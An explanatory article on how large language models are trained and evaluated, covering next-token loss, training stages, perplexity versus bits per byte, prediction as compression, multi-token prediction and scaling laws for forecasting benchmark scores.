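# Training and evaluation objectives of large language models: next-token loss, rewards and benchmarks

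## The stages of training and the three roles of a score

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one, as do software agents that write code or carry out long office tasks. The network's behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and even a fairly small model has several billion of them. A training algorithm adjusts the weights in several stages to lower or raise some measured quantity. Developers also track quantities that the algorithm does not optimize, especially scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Someone who says a company "trained its model for the test" may be referring to either kind of quantity.

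### Tokens, probabilities and gradient descent

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary that usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given some text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", as well as to "pizza", "to" and every other token in the vocabulary. To produce text, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

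The next-token loss turns the quality of such predictions into one number, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, outlines how training uses it. The weights start at random values. The model predicts each token of a training text from the tokens before it, the program computes the loss, and a calculation known as backpropagation works out how to change the weights so that this text becomes more probable. More exactly, backpropagation gives a slope for every weight: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved a little. The full list of slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step downhill:

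new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Practical algorithms refine this rule but keep its logic. They take a great many tiny steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage. The model with 7 billion weights was trained with a learning rate of at most 0.0003 and about 4 million tokens per step, and pretraining alone took well over a million steps.

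Gradient descent works only on a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights, such as the probability the model assigns to "chocolate". The number of correct answers in an exam almost always stays the same when one weight changes by a millionth, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. This is one reason a benchmark score rarely serves as a training loss.

### Pretraining, mid-training and post-training

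Pretraining comes first, and its objective is to lower the next-token loss on a very large and varied corpus. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The corpus for Olmo 3 contained 5.9 trillion tokens. About three quarters of it came from web pages, and most of the rest came from academic PDFs and code.

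Mid-training also aims to lower next-token loss, but on a smaller body of text that developers pick for the skills they want. The term is recent and has no settled definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces it to an OpenAI job advertisement of mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses a working definition of a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning, on more specialised data, often code, mathematics and instructions, with some general text mixed in. Olmo 3's mid-training covered 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the pretraining total, and was followed by a short stage on long documents. Other developers use more data. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, describe an NVIDIA recipe of up to 500 billion tokens, mostly whole code repositories and records of software changes,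 with a small share of transcripts of agents at work. They put this material between pretraining and fine-tuning because whole repositories are too long to fit in the short passages used in pretraining, and a very long fine-tuning stage can reduce what the model later gains from reinforcement learning.

At this point the model is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been systematically trained to be an assistant. Post-training does that, usually in several steps with different objectives. Supervised fine-tuning lowers the next-token loss on demonstrations of good answers, counting only the answer tokens. Preference tuning, commonly done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of a better answer relative to a worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and the algorithm makes high-reward answers more probable. The reward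 may come from a second model trained to predict human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) or from a program that checks whether the answer is right (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, RLVR).

The order of these steps varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through them. Olmo 2 was trained on demonstrations, then with DPO, then with checkable rewards. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage. One experimental branch of Olmo 3 skipped demonstrations and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

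Pretraining takes most of the computing time, but later stages can account for much of a model's benchmark score. Training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 47 days of text prediction, including a day and a half of mid-training, and about 9 days of post-training. *How2Everything* (2026) tested successive versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 2 on writing how-to instructions. The score was 10.4 at the end of pretraining, 22.3 after mid-training and 27.4 after post-training. Some of the gain from mid-training probably reflects practice with instructions and question-and-answer text more than new knowledge, since the mid-training data already contained such material. In the 1-billion-weight version, post-training lowered the score slightly, from 6.4 to 6.0.

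People who build and follow these models also disagree about which stage of training matters most. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many other techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in OpenAI's own loss figures, so the company's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The two views are compatible if a base model contains far more than early post-training could draw out of it, but they do imply that a base model's loss is not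 a measure of the finished product's ability.

### Optimising, choosing and reporting

A score can have three roles. The training algorithm may optimise it, using its gradient to update the weights. Developers may use it to choose between several models or datasets, keeping the one that scores best. They may also report it to outsiders in a paper, in a launch announcement or on a leaderboard.

These roles were kept unusually distinct in the development of Olmo 3. The training algorithm for the base model optimised only next-token loss. Ettinger and colleagues built a suite of 43 benchmark tasks to guide their decisions about data. They also set four benchmarks aside, did not run Olmo 3 on them before release, and then reported the results. They took this precaution because repeatedly choosing by a score inflates it, since some of the many candidates do well on those particular questions by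 luck or by a narrow fit. The published results suggest that this inflation is hard to measure. On the mathematics tasks that guided development, the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 base model was level with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (61.9 against 62.0), but on the mathematics benchmark that had been set aside it trailed by more than ten points (29.6 against 40.3). Inflation could explain that gap, but Google's Gemma 3 27B stayed within about a point of Olmo 3 on both, so the gap may have another cause.

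Developers can steer a model with benchmarks that never enter its gradient, as the Olmo 3 team did when choosing pretraining data. The team had to decide how much text to take from each source and topic, including 24 topics of web pages. They trained many very small models, each with 30 million weights, on different mixtures, using about five models for every category in the mix. Models that small score close to chance on exams, so the team measured how much probability each one gave to the correct answers to the benchmark questions. They then fitted a formula for each task to predict any mixture's score, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average, within limits on how often a text may repeat. The chosen mixture contained far more science, mathematics and software text than the web does. In a check with models of 1 billion weights, it improved the average result, though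 results on 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse.

The full-size model then trained on ordinary documents in the chosen proportions. Its gradients came only from the next-token loss on those documents, not from benchmark questions, but the benchmarks had determined the proportions. When the researchers switched to a development suite that stressed question answering, mathematics or coding, the procedure produced a mixture that favoured that ability.

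The whole pipeline can be seen as a search of this kind. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) formulates it as choosing the pretraining, mid-training and post-training that together maximise the final model's task score. Singhal and colleagues work this way. Their mid-training optimises next-token loss, but they judge each candidate by giving it identical fine-tuning and counting how many real software faults it then repairs. They had hoped to use measurements on the base model as a shortcut, but found that these did not track the later results closely enough to guide decisions. With checkable rewards, training is even closer to testing, because the algorithm optimises a task score directly, although careful developers keep the training problems separate from those of the benchmark.

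Word-for-word recall of the training text was never a stated goal of any of these stages. Ettinger and colleagues list "knowledge recall" among their aims for Olmo 3, but they test it with factual questions, which a model can answer in any wording. Greene says the hope behind pretraining is that regularities the model absorbs from old sequences will help it predict future ones. Training can still reward verbatim recall in effect, because the loss on a passage falls when the model gives its exact tokens a higher probability, whether it does so from a grasp of the language or because it has stored the passage.

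### What developers have reported since 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, the main result was how well it predicted text. Six of the ten rows in its table of records reported either perplexity, which is the next-token loss on a different scale, or bits per character, a closely related measure. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 39.14 to 18.34. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree without specific training, but OpenAI described its scores on these tasks as far from the state of the art.

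*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reviews how the emphasis moved to tasks with GPT-3 in 2020. With few-shot prompting, a user could put a handful of solved examples before a question, and the model would often follow their pattern with no change to its weights. GPT-3 scored 43.9% this way on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects. In 2022, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make InstructGPT follow instructions, then released ChatGPT to the public in November. By March 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% on MMLU.

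In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) groups it with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that reinforcement learning could teach reasoning itself. Checkable rewards became the main focus over the next two years. By then, MMLU was no longer informative because o1 scored 91.8%, above the estimated level of human experts, and strong models' scores were clustered near the top.

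Agent tasks took its place in 2025 and 2026. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix a real bug in a software project. The best score rose from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026, according to Kaliaperumal's figures, so this benchmark is nearly saturated too. Recent launch announcements emphasize even longer tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with large software migrations, three working electronic devices and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours.

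On November 22, 2026, Pachocki brought the loss back as a published result by releasing OpenAI's figures. He proposed that AI companies adopt the measure as a common basis for safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) explains that the figures cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Another company's loss on its own code would not be directly comparable.

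## Computing the next-token loss

The figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 are next-token losses under another name, log-perplexity. Many papers call the same quantity cross-entropy loss. To compute it, a program runs the model over a text and looks up, at each position, the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. It takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

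loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens, Σ is the sum over them, and the vertical bar means "given". Each token adds the negative logarithm of its probability to the sum, which is zero when the model gave the token probability 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of these token probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the weights that minimise the loss also maximise the probability of the training text.

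### Perplexity and bits per byte

Suppose a text begins "The soup" and continues " is too cold", which the tokenizer splits into " is", " too" and " cold". The model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and their mean is 1.46. Perplexity is the exponential of that mean, here 4.3. On average, the model was as uncertain as if 4.3 tokens were equally likely.

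Suppose a second model's tokenizer splits "cold" into "co" and "ld", with probabilities of 0.125 and 0.8. These multiply to 0.1, so the whole continuation is as probable as before. The total loss is still 4.38, but it is now divided by four tokens instead of three.

| | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole continuation | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Mean loss per token | 1.46 | 1.10 |
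| Perplexity | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Bits per byte | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The second model has a much better perplexity, but it predicted the text no better than the first. This misleading difference disappears when the loss is measured in bits per byte. Dividing the total loss by ln 2 converts it to 6.32 bits, and the continuation is 12 bytes long (one for each letter and space), so both models score 0.53 bits per byte.

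Perplexities are therefore comparable only between models that share a tokenizer. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model that is strong in Korean, gives the size of its pretraining corpus as 12.5 trillion tokens, and reports that any of the other tokenizers it considers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion. Longer tokens are individually harder to predict, so a model like this would have a higher perplexity than one with shorter tokens that predicted the text equally well. For this reason, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on a Chinese model with openly released weights, uses bits per byte to compare models from different companies. On the test portion of the Pile, a public text collection, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.548, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 0.542 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B 0.638.

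### Why the loss cannot reach zero

Text does not fully determine its own continuation, so even a perfect predictor has some loss. If "tea" follows a certain phrase 75% of the time and "coffee" 25%, a model that gives exactly these probabilities has an expected loss of 0.56. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two words has a loss of 0.69, and one that puts 99% on "tea" and 1% on "coffee" has a loss of 1.16, even though "tea" is the better guess. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

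This holds in general. Write p for the true probability of each possible next token and q for the model's. Then

expected loss = −Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln (p/q)

The term −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the text, the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the true probabilities. It does not depend on the model. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. In the example, the entropy is 0.56, and the divergence is 0.13 for the even split and 0.60 for the overconfident model.

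Training can reduce only the divergence. Nobody knows the entropy of real text, so a loss of 1.5 does not show how much a model could still improve. But if two models with the same tokenizer have losses of 1.5 and 1.4 on the same large sample, the entropy cancels out and the gap of 0.1 is a difference in divergence. The entropy does not cancel out when the losses are measured on different texts. Source code is often more predictable than conversation, so a model can have a lower loss on code even when its predictions there are further from the best achievable.

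### Prediction as compression

The sum of logarithms in the loss is also the length of a compressed file. Claude Shannon proved in a 1948 paper that no lossless code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces the link between compression and language modelling to that paper and another from 1951. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how a language model can come close to Shannon's limit by using arithmetic coding.

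The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece for every possible next token, each with a width equal to the model's probability for that token. It keeps the actual token's piece and divides it in the same way for the following token. For " is too cold", the interval shrinks to a width of 0.5, then 0.125, then 0.0125. The encoder then sends a binary number that identifies this last interval. Seven or eight bits are enough, compared with 96 for the uncompressed text. The decoder runs the same model, so it gets the same divisions. It finds the piece that contains the number, reads off the first token, and divides that piece to find the next one.

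The ideal length is the 6.32 bits from the worked example, and rounding adds a bit or two to the whole message, whatever its length. Over many texts, the average length is the cross-entropy, and the divergence is the average number of bits wasted because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) notes that a model close to the true distribution compresses close to the theoretical limit. Conversely, any compressor implies a predictor that gives higher probability to continuations that take fewer extra bits, and Delétang and colleagues used ordinary file compressors to generate data this way.

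"Language Modeling Is Compression" reports how well language models compress images and audio. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, shrank patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, shrank the patches to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, shrank the speech to 30.3%. A tiny network trained only on Wikipedia more than doubled the size of the patches.

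These rates leave out the model, which the decoder also needs. Llama 2 with 7 billion weights compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the program gzip, but including the weights brought the total to 14 times the original, so this would not save disk space. The rate without the weights is still the relevant measure of how well the model predicts, because it is the loss in other units.

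### The choice of held-out text

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Developers use held-out text because a model may have memorized parts of its training data, but they must still choose which held-out text to use. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark covering 546 domains from 16 sources, including a hundred Reddit communities, a hundred programming languages, academic papers by field and two sets of tweets that represent different dialects of American English.

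To see how training data affects the results, Magnusson and colleagues trained six models of 1 billion weights, each on a different well-known corpus, and kept everything else the same. Models trained only on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, did badly on some domains and did not steadily improve there with more training. In an extreme case, a model can have a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that overlaps with it, while an even guess over the whole vocabulary would score about 50,000. They warn that such gaps can come from how the files were cleaned and formatted rather than from the model's grasp of the subject. An average over all domains would have hidden this anomaly or, worse, been distorted by it.

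To compare models fairly, they deleted every training document that shared a paragraph with the test text, ignoring very short paragraphs and code, because leaked passages lower the loss without improving general prediction. They also sampled domains equally and gave every model its text in the same format. They used the same vocabulary for every model where they could, and bits per byte where they could not. Bits per byte does not fully correct for different vocabularies, because a model can usually split a string into tokens in several ways, such as "cold" into one token or two, and the standard calculation counts only one of them.

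Companies often prefer to measure loss on their own text. OpenAI used its own codebase, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) likewise uses an internal codebase to evaluate a coding model built by further training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. Private code is less likely to have leaked into the training data. However, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement, and a low loss on one company's code is weak evidence of a low loss on other kinds of text, such as medical prose.

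### What a low loss rewards

The average gives every token the same weight, so in a worked calculation the digit that decides the answer counts as much as a comma. Magnusson and colleagues found that a few very common strings account for most of the loss, so a model can improve its average noticeably by predicting ordinary words and punctuation better.

The loss measures how well the model predicts the text, whether or not the text is true. If 70% of the pages containing a certain sentence complete it with a popular error, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives that error a probability of 70%. Predicting an encyclopedia well requires many facts, because encyclopedias are mostly right. But Paloma also contains posts from 4chan and Gab, two forums known for extremist content, and a lower loss on those posts means only that the model predicts them better.

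A low loss on a long text can also hide a decisive mistake. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved this for models copying a string of zeros and ones. Their proof covers a broad class of Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, and assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token. Suppose such a model copies some endless string correctly and with near certainty, however much of it one supplies. Then for every sufficiently long stretch of that string, there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly with a loss almost as low.

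The argument uses an earlier theorem that changing one token of a very long input barely changes these networks' output probabilities. Suppose a model has to copy a string of a thousand zeros, and then the same string with a one as its last digit. Its predictions for the two are nearly identical, so it ends both copies with a zero. If it gives the correct last digit of the second string a probability of 0.001, the loss on that digit is 6.9, which raises the average over a thousand digits by 0.007. The gradient shrinks along with the average, so training on the second string does little to correct the error. Google's Gemma 3 4B followed this pattern on strings of up to about a thousand digits, though noisily, in part because it sometimes predicted a line break too early. The theorem establishes that such strings exist, but not how often ordinary text contains anything like them.

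Veličković and colleagues also examine what happens when developers choose between models by perplexity. They consider yes-or-no questions and a model that is always equally confident. With accuracy a and confidence c, its loss is

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln (1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with 75% confidence has a loss of 0.51. One that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence has a loss of 0.70, so a developer who selects by loss would reject the more accurate model. In tests on a small network, loss favored the less accurate model mainly when the test data differed from the training data. It is debatable how far this is a defect, because someone who acts on a model's stated probabilities has good reason to avoid the overconfident one, while someone who only marks answers right or wrong does not.

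### The cipher experiments

Training on probable text can also affect how well a model performs tasks where probability should be irrelevant. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, on simple mechanical tasks. One was decoding rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence (such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"), but only 13% when it was an improbable jumble of words.

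Their explanation starts from Bayes' rule:

p(message | cipher text) ∝ p(cipher text | message) × p(message)

For a perfect decoder, only one message fits the cipher text, so the last factor has no effect. A model that decodes the cipher imperfectly is left with several candidates and tends to output the most likely sentence among them. GPT-4's mistakes fit this account. It decoded a sentence in which names "were chanted for security reasons" as saying that they "were changed". The frequency of the task also mattered. GPT-4 got at least half the messages right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones on the web, and under 3% with every other shift. The researchers used plain prompts and claimed only that some cases are harder than others for these models, not that the hard cases are impossible.

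Those results describe an earlier generation of models. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that prompting a model to work letter by letter greatly improved decoding, though it remained far from perfect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason. Its accuracy on the cipher was much higher, but still ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable, and it tended to produce longer reasoning for the improbable ones. It handled a shift of 12 about as well as the far more common 13 when the messages were probable, but did worse on 12 when they were less probable.

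Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, which does not reason at length unless prompted. At a shift of 3, it decoded all 25 messages made of English words but only 7 of 25 made of nonsense words. They suspect that the model had memorised common words in their coded form. A preference for probable output would produce the same gap, and their test cannot distinguish between these explanations. *CipherBank* (2025) found that many answers from o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were almost correct, which suggests that the models had largely worked out the cipher but made mistakes in applying it.

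By April 2026 the basic task had become easy. Sweigart (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, gave several current chatbots a request in rot-13 and found that even their quick modes could read it. The trial was informal and used ordinary English in the most common shift, so it doesn't show whether newer models still do worse on improbable answers.

### Other prediction objectives

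Next-token prediction has one target at each position and uses only the text to its left. Masked prediction drops the second restriction. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to restore hidden tokens, about 15% of the text, from the words on both sides:

loss = −average of ln p(hidden token | all visible tokens)

This suits a model that sorts or searches text. It is awkward for one that writes, because the model does not learn to continue a text in order, and the probabilities of the hidden tokens do not multiply to give the probability of the whole text. There is thus no ordinary perplexity either. The makers of the large 2026 models discussed below kept left-to-right prediction, but masks have found a secondary use. In *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026), a row of mask tokens follows the text so far, and the model fills in all of them in one pass to write faster.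 (The goldfish loss, a different variant, skips some tokens in the sum to limit word-for-word recall.)

Fill-in-the-middle training keeps the same loss formula but rearranges the documents. A program cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle part to the end, with special markers to show where the pieces belong. The model still predicts tokens from left to right, but when it predicts the middle part, it has already seen the text that follows it in the original document. Code editors need this ability to suggest code at the cursor. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) notes that Meta's Code Llama models could fill in code without further fine-tuning because Meta had trained them this way.

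DeepSeek-V3 used fill-in-the-middle at a rate of 10%, after its developers found with an earlier model that the method did not harm ordinary prediction. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a code-completion model whose rate changed during training. The rate was 50% of all documents at first, 10% during training on more carefully chosen material, and then 50% again, but only for code. The method has since spread to mid-training for software agents. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026) replaces the random cuts with pieces of code that the rest of the program depends on and that the model can reasonably infer, and inserts written reasoning before the answer. Scores rose on coding-agent benchmarks and on tests of using other tools. Fill-in-the-middle also affects recall. In a controlled comparison, *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle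 Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) found that ordinary training gave high confidence to long exact passages more often than fill-in-the-middle training did.

Multi-token prediction does change the formula. At each position the model also predicts tokens further ahead:

loss = −Σ [ln p(next token) + ln p(token after that) + … + ln p(nth token ahead)]

*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts the next n tokens using only the text up to the current position. Most of the network is shared, and n small output sections, or heads, each predict one of the tokens. The idea is that next-token prediction relies too much on local patterns, such as the end of a word already begun, and gives too little weight to the choices that determine what follows.

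Their results depended on model size and task. The 13-billion-weight model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises, than a next-token model of the same size, but the smallest models did worse than their next-token equivalents. On multiple-choice tests of language, 7-billion-weight models gained nothing from predicting two tokens and lost a little from predicting four. On school mathematics, predicting two tokens helped early in training but hurt by 500 billion training tokens. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) also describes the benefit for smaller models as limited.

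DeepSeek-V3 applied the method to a very large model, but it predicts only one extra token, through an added module that also receives the true next token as input. The extra loss has a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens of training and 0.1 for the rest. In a trial with a model of 229 billion weights, the extra loss lowered bits per byte on the Pile only from 0.658 to 0.657. HumanEval rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, and most other benchmarks rose by a point or two, though MMLU fell from 67.5 to 66.6. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the model solved 15 more, but a smaller model showed the same pattern, with no change in bits per byte and gains on most tasks. Bits per byte on ordinary text can evidently stay almost the same while a model gets better at writing whole programs.

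The extra module can also speed up generation. After training, developers can discard it or use it to draft the token after next, which the main model then checks and accepts or rejects. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the main model accepts 80% to 90% of these drafts, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

Multi-token prediction is now common in large open models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps its predecessor's arrangement. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) uses the same design, also lowering the weight from 0.3 to 0.1. It reports the largest gains on reasoning tasks, and later adds two more modules only to speed up drafting. Composer 2 also has multi-token prediction layers for speed. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, adds Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 to the list and argues that the developers of all these models are using a flawed loss.

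The flaw is in the extra head's training signal. When the extra head predicts a token two places ahead, the ordinary head predicts the same token one step later, with more context. Teoh shows that the gradient of the extra loss is exactly the sum of two parts. One moves the extra head's prediction toward that later prediction. The other comes from the difference between the later prediction and the single token that appeared, and it is mostly noise, since even a perfect forecast of 75% "tea" differs from whichever token appears. Teoh removes the noisy part from the updates to the extra heads and the shared network. In models from 167 million to 1.2 billion weights, this lowered next-token perplexity and sped up generation at every size. Teoh expects the advantage to grow with scale, because larger models make better forecasts while the noise of single tokens stays the same, but the models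 tested were far smaller than those that would use the method.

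## Predicting benchmark scores from the loss

Developers cannot try out many versions of a model when each one takes weeks to train, so they usually train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned size. This predicts the next-token loss fairly well. Benchmark scores are harder to forecast, and researchers disagree about how closely the scores follow the loss.

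### Scaling laws for the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied how the loss changes with the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing power. They found power laws, in trends that covered more than seven orders of magnitude. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training tokens, their formula is

loss = [(Nc/N)^(αN/αD) + Dc/D]^αD

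where Nc, Dc and the two exponents are constants that come from the fit. Such laws usually assume that everything else stays the same, including the architecture and the training data, as *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) points out.

Most later work uses a simpler form from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and unlimited text, so it is an estimate of the text's entropy. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows.

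Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted this formula to models of 14 million to 600 million weights and got E = 1.35, A = 205, B = 16,597, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. For a model with 300 million weights and 6 billion training tokens, the three terms are 1.35, 0.82 and 0.93, which gives a loss of about 3.09. Doubling the weights lowers it to 2.95, and doubling the tokens lowers it to 2.85. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so either change doubles the compute, and adding text is the better choice here. The best split of a fixed amount of compute is the one at which a little more compute would lower the loss equally whether it went to weights or tokens. If α and β are equal, weights and tokens should grow at the same rate, so with a hundred times the compute, each should grow tenfold.

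Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that extra compute should go mostly into more weights. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. They tested this by training Chinchilla with as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with 70 billion weights instead of 280 billion and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU. The exact constants are less certain than the general conclusion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt based on a partial reconstruction of the data, disputes the original paper's confidence intervals.

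Part of the disagreement between the two laws came from how researchers handled small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined how much a law depends on tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning rate. They fitted laws to models of 4 million to 34 million weights and tested them on one of 268 million. When they tried 4 random combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. A rough one appeared with 64 combinations, but it was accurate only with 256. Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A poorly tuned small model has a higher loss than a well-tuned one of the same size, which distorts the curve.

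Even a well-tuned law becomes unreliable far from the data it was fitted to. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the formula to separate samples of training runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart farther away, because the estimates of E varied widely. Qin and colleagues' 95% interval for E runs from 1.0 to 1.6. In another test, they fitted their law, which also covers repeated and paraphrased text, only to models of 14 million and 30 million weights. It predicted the losses of models 2 to 20 times larger with a typical error of about 8%. At a loss of 3, that is an error of 0.24, as large as the gain from doubling the training text in the example above. Qin and colleagues consider this a clean transfer, and it may be for planning a budget.

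### Two steps or one

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, extended the forecast to benchmarks. They trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion weights on three datasets, and related benchmark performance to perplexity by a power law:

score = a × perplexity^c + b

The constants a, b and c again come from the fit. Predicting the loss of two larger runs required experiments with only a 300th of those runs' compute. Predicting their average benchmark error required a 20th, which is 15 times as much.

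Meta used a different two-step method for Llama 3, according to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. The first step predicts how much probability the finished model will give to the correct answers of a multiple-choice benchmark, expressed as a negative logarithm L. The second step converts L to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

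accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is roughly the score from guessing, a is the range above it, L₀ is the midpoint of the curve and k is its steepness. This probability is more specific than the loss on general text, and the Olmo 3 team used a similar measure for its very small models.

Krajewski and colleagues, who worked at Apple, argue that errors in the first step grow in the second. They predict accuracy directly from the training compute C:

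−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. On a test with four options, 55% accuracy becomes 0.40. Suppose Q is 0.01 at some budget and every tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. Over the next four tenfold increases, Q rises to 0.10, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75. The formula produces the slow start, steep middle and slow finish that real benchmark curves often have.

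They fitted the law to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger, the largest of which trained a model with 17 billion weights. Averaged over the benchmarks, the direct forecast missed by 1.5 percentage points, and two versions of the two-step forecast missed by 4.4 and 4.7. The direct forecast was much less accurate on some benchmarks than on others, missing by 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

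These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate only a fairly short distance. The runs shared one training recipe and one mix of web text, code and mathematics, and the researchers excluded scores within five points of chance because they were too noisy. Models trained only on web pages stayed near chance on mathematics and code, and the researchers could fit only 8 of the 12 benchmarks. Forecasts can use compute in place of the loss only if the training data stay the same.

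### Smooth loss and abrupt accuracy

A steady fall in the loss can produce a sudden rise in accuracy. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and the model gives each correct token the same probability. The chance of a fully correct answer is then that probability to the tenth power.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each correct token | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
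| Loss per token | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| All ten tokens correct | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% |

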